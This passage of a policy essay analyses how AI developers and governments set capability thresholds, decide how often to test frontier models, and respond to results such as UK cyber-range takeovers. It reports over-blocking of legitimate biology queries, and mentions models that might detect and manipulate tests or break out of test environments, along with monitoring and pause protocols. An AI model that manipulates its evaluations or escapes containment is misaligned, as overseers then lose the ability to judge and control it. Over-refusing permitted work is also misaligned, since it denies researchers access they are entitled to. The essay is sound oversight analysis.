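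Lawmakers have nevertheless chosen numbers, usually the total of calculations a developer uses to train a model.

| Rule | Training compute | Effect | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | The European Commission can amend it |
| California's frontier AI law | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning | The model counts as a frontier model, with heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | The legislature can amend it, with yearly advice from a state department |
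| US executive order of October 2023 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Developers had to report safety tests to the government | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

These numbers are used for a less demanding purpose than capability thresholds. They determine which developers must test and report, not whether a model is dangerous. Developers can also estimate a model's figure before training starts, so regulators know early which developers to monitor.

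But thresholds based on computing power go out of date in two ways. Developers use more computing power each year, so more models exceed the threshold, including some that add little danger. Developers also learn to achieve the same capabilities with less computing power, so a dangerous model can stay below it. Anthropic illustrates its definition of AI progress with a hypothetical year in which computing power and training efficiency each triple. If both kept tripling every year, then after about two years and one month a developer could match a model at the EU's threshold with a tenth of the computing power. The largest training runs would also have grown tenfold, enough to go from the EU's threshold to California's.

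Size is already an unreliable guide to danger. Anthropic treats its small model, Haiku 5.5, as having crossed CB-1. In May 2025, it was unsure whether its largest model had crossed that level. The 2023 executive order partly accounted for this problem by setting a limit a thousand times lower for models trained on biological data.

The EU's rule is the best designed of the three because a model above its threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. A developer can argue that such a model does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. If the threshold becomes outdated, regulators can still cover the right models while they work on a new one. Under the Californian law, a model below the threshold is not a frontier model until the legislature changes the definition.

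### The cost of false alarms

Cautious thresholds stop legitimate work as well as attacks. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that by August the company had cut the number of blocks by about 85% but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Most of the original blocks were therefore probably unnecessary, though the company may not have known which ones at launch.

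When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter blocks far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose one biology question in a million comes from an attacker, and a filter stops 99% of dangerous questions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. It would block about 10,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one. Researchers who lose access may switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards, which would leave the public no safer.

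In cybersecurity, false alarms can directly increase the danger, because defenders need to find the same flaws that attackers do. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get round its cyber filters, and said it was working to reduce false alarms. It also offers its strongest model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general public gets Fable, with strong safeguards, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This should reduce the burden on established institutions, but it probably helps students and independent researchers less.

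Some evidence suggests that the filters stop real threats. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This is the company's own account, and it does not establish that the scientists intended to make a weapon or that the models would have helped them much.

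Developers can usually undo a false alarm quickly. Anthropic loosened its biology filters within weeks, whereas treaty members would need another formal decision to take a chemical off the Schedules. Developers can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence of danger than governments can. But a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded, as it could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so it needs much stronger evidence of safety before releasing a model for download.

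### Where the comparison with the treaties breaks down

The chemical board could not examine a Novichok that no government had given it. Anthropic, by contrast, can test Opus 5.5 without safeguards, repeat the tests and bring in experts to look for abilities its own staff missed.

The board could do little about missing evidence except ask governments for help. A developer can often get more evidence by paying for more tests, so it has less excuse for leaving a question open. In September 2026, Anthropic was still unsure whether any model had crossed CB-1, 16 months after uncertainty first led it to apply safeguards. Because the safeguards were already in place, the company had little reason of its own to pay for a clear answer, but competitors would benefit from one, as would regulators deciding whether to require similar protections.

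Direct testing can also miss dangerous capabilities. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The company also warns in its current policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", a problem that chemists do not face when they test a sample.

The greater weakness is that developers judge themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other senior official make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company's policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at other times.

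Other outside testing can be quite limited. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model for its capability tests, under an unpaid agreement. The tests covered AI research, not weapons, and METR did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. By contrast, the chemical treaty's science board must pass on the reports it receives from working groups unaltered.

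Developers can also change a rule shortly before they apply it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters rather than from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. On 26 May 2026, it revised the definition of CB-2, saying the new wording better matched the threat. Two weeks later, it released Mythos 5 after making its "much less clear" judgement that the model fell below that threshold. Both changes may have been improvements, but outsiders would have more reason to trust them if someone independent had approved them or if they had applied only to later models.

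Safeguards can also fail after a developer has decided to use them. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). It also downgraded a verdict from February. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but outsiders would have struggled to discover it themselves. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty can check what governments declare, but no inspector has a comparable right to check whether an AI company's filters are on.

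## Deciding how often to evaluate AI models

A capability threshold is of little use if a model crosses it between tests. Developers therefore have to decide what should prompt a new evaluation and how long they can go without one. Both decisions depend on how fast models improve. METR tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR used to estimate that time horizons on software tasks doubled every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

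### What prompts an evaluation

The rules now in force use several kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| Calendar | Anthropic: a risk report every three to six months. EU code: an updated report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Measured progress | Anthropic: a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has analysed |
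| Release | OpenAI: findings published with each frontier model |
| Internal use | Anthropic: an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. California: a summary of risks from internal use every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
| Training | OpenAI: monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |

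Added computing power has become less important as a trigger for evaluations. Anthropic's first policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. The company extended the three-month limit to six months in October 2024 and dropped both rules when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The EU code still lists training compute among the triggers a developer may choose.

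Anthropic's current timetable applies to published reports, not to the tests behind them. Since July 2026, a report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days earlier. If reports come six months apart, outsiders could wait seven months to read about a model that the company began using internally just after the cut-off date. A separate 30-day rule for internal models should shorten the wait in the most serious cases, but it covers only misalignment and automated research, and the 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the risk is significantly greater.

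OpenAI has moved its checks earlier in a model's life. In April 2025, it promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish findings with each frontier release. By the summer of 2026, it had reason to check sooner. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed failures that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. Staff paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on those failures.

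In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to many more training runs. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trial and error. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate measures for research, internal use and public release.

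Checking earlier makes sense because a model can cause harm before its release. Thieves can steal it, staff can misuse it, and a model with strong hacking skills might break out of its test environment.

### Calendar reviews and event triggers

Evaluating models on a fixed schedule does not require anyone to admit that anything has changed. A company approaching a launch may be slow to conclude that its new model is "significantly" more capable, but it cannot dispute that six months have passed. Members of the weapons treaties likewise have to discuss science at a review conference even when no government wants to raise a particular danger.

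The drawback of a fixed schedule is that it does not adjust when AI progress speeds up. A seven-month interval between tests that once allowed one doubling now allows almost two.

Event triggers can keep pace with progress, and the chemical treaty has some. After the Salisbury poisoning, for example, the science board answered the Director-General's request for advice within about two months, but the event in that case was an attack. An event trigger is useful only if the event comes before the harm and someone is sure to notice it. The start of a large training run meets both conditions, as does a plan to give a model new tools or let staff use it.

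The chemical treaty schedules reviews at long intervals and also lets events trigger them, largely at one official's discretion. Anthropic's intervals are much shorter, but its event triggers also depend on judgement. A safer rule would require a new evaluation after a fixed period or a specified amount of progress, whichever came first.

### How long a developer can wait

Suppose a measured capability doubles every *d* months, and a developer sets the alert threshold at 1/*b* of the capability threshold (a quarter, if *b* is 4). A model that has just reached the alert threshold is log₂(*b*) doublings from the capability threshold, so it will get there in *d* × log₂(*b*) months.

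In the worst case, the model reaches the alert threshold just after a test. The developer finds out at the next test, *T* months later, and then needs a further *L* months, the response lag, to put safeguards in place. Both periods have to fit into the time available, so

*T* ≤ *d* × log₂(*b*) − *L*.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a fourfold buffer, the model takes 7.2 months to go from one threshold to the other. Subtracting the three-month lag leaves 4.2 months as the longest safe interval between tests. The table keeps the same buffer and lag but varies the doubling time. It includes two estimates from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, for hacking tasks.

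| Doubling time | Basis | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025 | 13 months |
| 7 months | METR's earlier estimate, software tasks | 11 months |
| 4.7 months | AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 | 6.4 months |
| 3.6 months | METR, largely software tasks, November 2026 | 4.2 months |
| 1.8 months | Hypothetical further halving | 0.6 months |

The interval between evaluations shrinks faster than the doubling time because the lag stays the same. At a doubling time of 1.5 months, the lag would use up the whole buffer, so even continuous testing would give too little warning.

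The formula can also be turned round to find the buffer that a given timetable needs:

*b* ≥ 2^((*T* + *L*)/*d*).

A developer that tests every six months and takes three months to respond needs a buffer of about 5.7. A response lag of 21 months, roughly the time treaty members took to list the Novichoks after Salisbury, would require a buffer of about 57, not counting the interval between tests. A nine-year lag would require a buffer of about a billion. An alert threshold set that far below the danger would not be useful, so any safeguard that needs a slow political decision would have to be agreed before the alert.

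By the same calculation, a review every five years is too infrequent to be the main check on AI. At the current pace, the measure grows about tenfold in one year and 100,000-fold in five. Even at the earlier pace, it would have grown about 380-fold in five years.

#### Testing by amount of progress

If a developer tests whenever the capability has grown by a factor *g*, the rule becomes

*g* ≤ *b* / 2^(*L*/*d*).

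With the same buffer, lag and doubling time, *g* is about 2.2, so the developer should test each time the capability slightly more than doubles. If the capability grows at a steady pace, this means testing every 4.2 months.

The two rules differ when progress speeds up unexpectedly. If the doubling time fell to two months without anyone noticing, a model could reach three times the capability threshold before safeguards were ready under the calendar rule. Under the progress rule, it could reach about 1.6 times the threshold, which is still a failure but a smaller one.

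A developer cannot know how much a capability has grown without testing it, so it needs another measure to decide when to test. Anthropic's first policy used effective compute, with a test after each fourfold increase and a sixfold safety buffer. After a fourfold increase, effective compute could grow only another 1.5 times before exceeding the buffer. If it grew ninefold a year, as in the company's illustration of baseline progress, Anthropic would have had just over two months to respond.

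#### Shortening the lag or stopping the clock

A developer that needs more time can lower its alert threshold. Using a buffer of eight instead of four increases the longest interval between evaluations from 4.2 to 7.8 months, but causes more false alarms. The developer can also prepare safeguards in advance, and cutting the lag from three months to one adds two months to the interval.

The three-month lag is only an assumption, and real lags vary between safeguards. OpenAI took some steps within a day of deciding that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra. Twelve days later, many research tasks involving Astra were still on hold because staff had not moved them to more secure systems.

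A company can deal with the lag by pausing work, since a model that nobody is training or using gets no more dangerous while staff build its safeguards. In August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. During such a pause, the delay costs the company money rather than endangering others. However, a pause does not reduce the danger from models that are already public or from competitors who continue their work.

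Anthropic is trying a modest version of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable models. At the current pace, the time horizon grows by only about 9% in two weeks, so the wait gains little time. It is useful because testers can examine a model before it starts helping to build its successor.

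### Britain's simulated networks in 2026

AISI's work on hacking between April and December 2026 is a good test of these calculations. The institute builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and directs models to attack them. It switches off the safeguards to find out what the models can do.

| Network | Protection | First models to take it over | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
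| The Last Ones | Weak | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, but with no active defenders | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | All 11 completed runs and all 12 runs |

The Last Ones, a cyber test, has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI warned at the time that tests on undefended networks would soon be so easy that they could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

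AISI then built Zero Energy, a cyber range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that designing, building and securing it took five months. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run took 15.4 hours. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

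An annual test could have missed this entire sequence. The 4.2-month interval does better. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, the next round of tests would have been due in mid-August, about a week after the results of OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra caused alarm. This match is partly luck, because the two models came from different companies and the formula describes one steady trend.

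The trend was also unsteady. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Anyone who had set a 13-month interval from the earlier figure would have had to shorten it by about 40% within three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

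#### Saturated tests

AISI calculates its doubling times from a set of shorter hacking tasks. The longest would take a human expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the set could no longer measure the limit of its abilities. Such a test can establish that a model has passed a certain level, but not whether it has reached a developer's alert threshold above that level.

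Harder tests take time to build, and models improve in the meantime. A capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2.6-fold in five months, the time that Zero Energy took. Developers and test-makers therefore need to start on the next test before models have mastered the current one.

#### Sudden jumps

In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run. A developer whose alert threshold was taking over the whole network would have had no warning before models succeeded every time. Testing more often might not have helped, because there may have been no release in between to test.

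Measures that give partial credit are better for alerts. The average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 16 to 22 between two models, and a developer could have set an alert at 20. Testing at several points during training also helps because it catches some of the stages between releases. OpenAI's August warning about Astra came from such a test, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold.

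#### Improvements without a new model

AISI also found that a later version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that rise could be due to chance, but the later version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to do. Someone relying on the earlier results would have underestimated the later version, which had the same name.

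Even an unchanged model can do more if its users spend more on running it or connect it to better software. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, on each short task to keep results comparable. It allowed up to 100 million on the cyber ranges and expected performance to keep improving beyond that. A developer should therefore retest a released model when better tools become available, because the evaluation at release covers only what people could do with the model at that time.

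### What the formula leaves out

A doubling time for software tasks does not measure how fast danger is growing. In the randomised trial that Hong and colleagues ran with novices, models that did well on written biology tests gave people no significant help in a laboratory, which is a reason not to assume that danger grows in step with performance on software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the wide use of METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the workforce.

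Progress may also be slower in other fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, but those measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check whether an answer is right. Developers have deliberately trained models in these areas. Much of the practical work of making a weapon is harder to check automatically, so a 3.6-month doubling time could be too short for biology. This is less likely for hacking, because a computer can easily check whether a program has broken into a system.

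Measurement error also matters. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower bound, so a developer with a fourfold buffer could not have told from this result whether the model was below the alert threshold or already past the capability threshold.

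A pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data is more reassuring about the speed of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. If the true doubling time were 10% shorter, the longest safe interval would fall only from 4.2 to about 3.5 months.

The time horizons were less certain. METR estimates how long each task takes a person, and those times vary from person to person. A consistent error as large as that variation would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a developer underestimated a model by that much, a fourfold buffer would shrink to a factor of about 1.7, which a model would cross in just under three months, so a three-month response would come too late however often the developer tested. The error would cancel out if the developer measured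 both thresholds with the same test, but it matters when the capability threshold describes something in the real world.

#### Progress that speeds itself up

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but AI is starting to speed up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the change.

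Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions.

The blog post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. METR's figures did not show this slowdown by November 2026, since a 3.6-month doubling time is also about tenfold a year. Progress may still slow, but a developer that tested less often because it expected a slowdown would be taking a large risk to save a few tests. It could instead wait until several results showed that progress had slowed.

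### Whether forecasts can replace tests

The record so far gives little evidence that experts can predict when a model will reach a threshold. If they could, developers could test mainly around that date.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

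Most of the experts did not expect a model to do that before 2030. The institute and its partners then ran the comparison and found that a model released in April 2025 had probably done so already. The experts had answered only a few months before that. A developer that trusted their dates would have run its tests years too late.

The survey was still useful because it showed which result would worry the experts and how much. They also thought that screening synthetic DNA orders and putting safeguards on models could together bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. Estimates like these can help a developer choose thresholds and safeguards in advance, but nobody can check the estimates yet because large epidemics are rare.

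Benjamin Todd found a similar pattern in a wider set of predictions, scoring 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd concluded that nearly all groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the public did so by the most. AI experts came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most and predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

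Errors that all point the same way are especially harmful here because a developer can't cancel them out by averaging several forecasts. If nearly all the forecasts are too late, averaging only makes the developer more confident in the wrong date. The developer could shift every forecast earlier, but the size of past errors may be a poor guide to the next one.

Forecasters can also be too quick to decide they were wrong. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra felt this was "much too conservative", but also warned that the estimates for the latest models were very noisy. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Results from the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but the original forecast may not have been far off.

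Forecasts are therefore best used to bring tests forward. If several forecasters expect a model to reach the alert threshold next month, the developer has good reason to test early, but if they expect it in five years, the developer should still test at its normal interval.

### Annual international assessments

Two international bodies now review AI for governments about once a year. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published its first full edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in between, in October and November 2025, because a yearly report could not keep up with the field.

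The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they are to produce one summary report and present it to a meeting of governments, held in Geneva in 2026 and due in New York in 2027. The co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

A yearly report would be frequent by the standards of the biological weapons treaty, whose members spent much of August 2026 arguing over whether reports should come every year or every five years. But the length of software task that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year, and most of the evidence in a yearly report predates it. Neither body tests unreleased models or can require a developer to do anything.

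They can do slower work that developers tend to neglect. Each year they could compare the doubling times developers had assumed with the actual ones, look for dangers that no company's thresholds cover, and report how long safeguards took to put in place. Short updates between reports could cover a jump like the one on Zero Energy. National authorities can respond faster still. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the day after AISI published its results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date.

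### Frequent tests and thorough ones

Frequent testing can become shallow, as Anthropic found in its first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were improving their methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, saying the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing more thoroughly.

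This is a serious objection, because a poor test can be worse than a late one. If testers fail to bring out what a model can do, managers may take the low score as evidence of safety and become less careful. A six-month interval was also well within the 11 months allowed by a fourfold buffer and a three-month lag when the doubling time was seven months. At the current pace, six months is too long unless the buffer is larger or the lag is shorter.

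Some tests are easy to repeat, however. Zero Energy took five months to build, but a typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in computing, so a dozen would cost about $2,000. Trials with people are much harder to repeat, since someone has to recruit participants, supervise them and grade their work. A company can run automated tests every month without losing time for careful trials, provided that different people do the two jobs.

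The EU code already allows for this division. It calls for "lighter-touch" evaluations at suitable points during a model's life, in addition to a full assessment before release. Developers would use the light tests only to decide whether to bring the full evaluation forward, never to clear a model.

Suppose a full evaluation takes two months and safeguards take another three. A developer that relied on a full evaluation every six months would need a buffer of about 8.3 at the current pace. If it also ran a light test every month and started a full evaluation as soon as a model reached the alert threshold, a buffer of about 3.2 would be enough. It could then set the alert threshold much closer to the real danger, with less disruption to harmless work. The smaller buffer is enough only if the light test reliably detects the capability, so the developer should check the test against each full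 evaluation.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If each light test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, a developer testing monthly would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing every four months would reduce that to 14%. A developer can limit the harm from false alarms by applying cheap temporary measures immediately and repeating the test before taking expensive ones.

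OpenAI goes further than monthly tests by continuously monitoring models' activity during training and use. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behaviour. If the alert indicates a possible breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

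Monitoring only detects what a model does, so a developer with good monitoring still has to run evaluations meant to find abilities the model hasn't shown. For example, a model that can attack a network may give no sign of that ability if nobody has asked it to.
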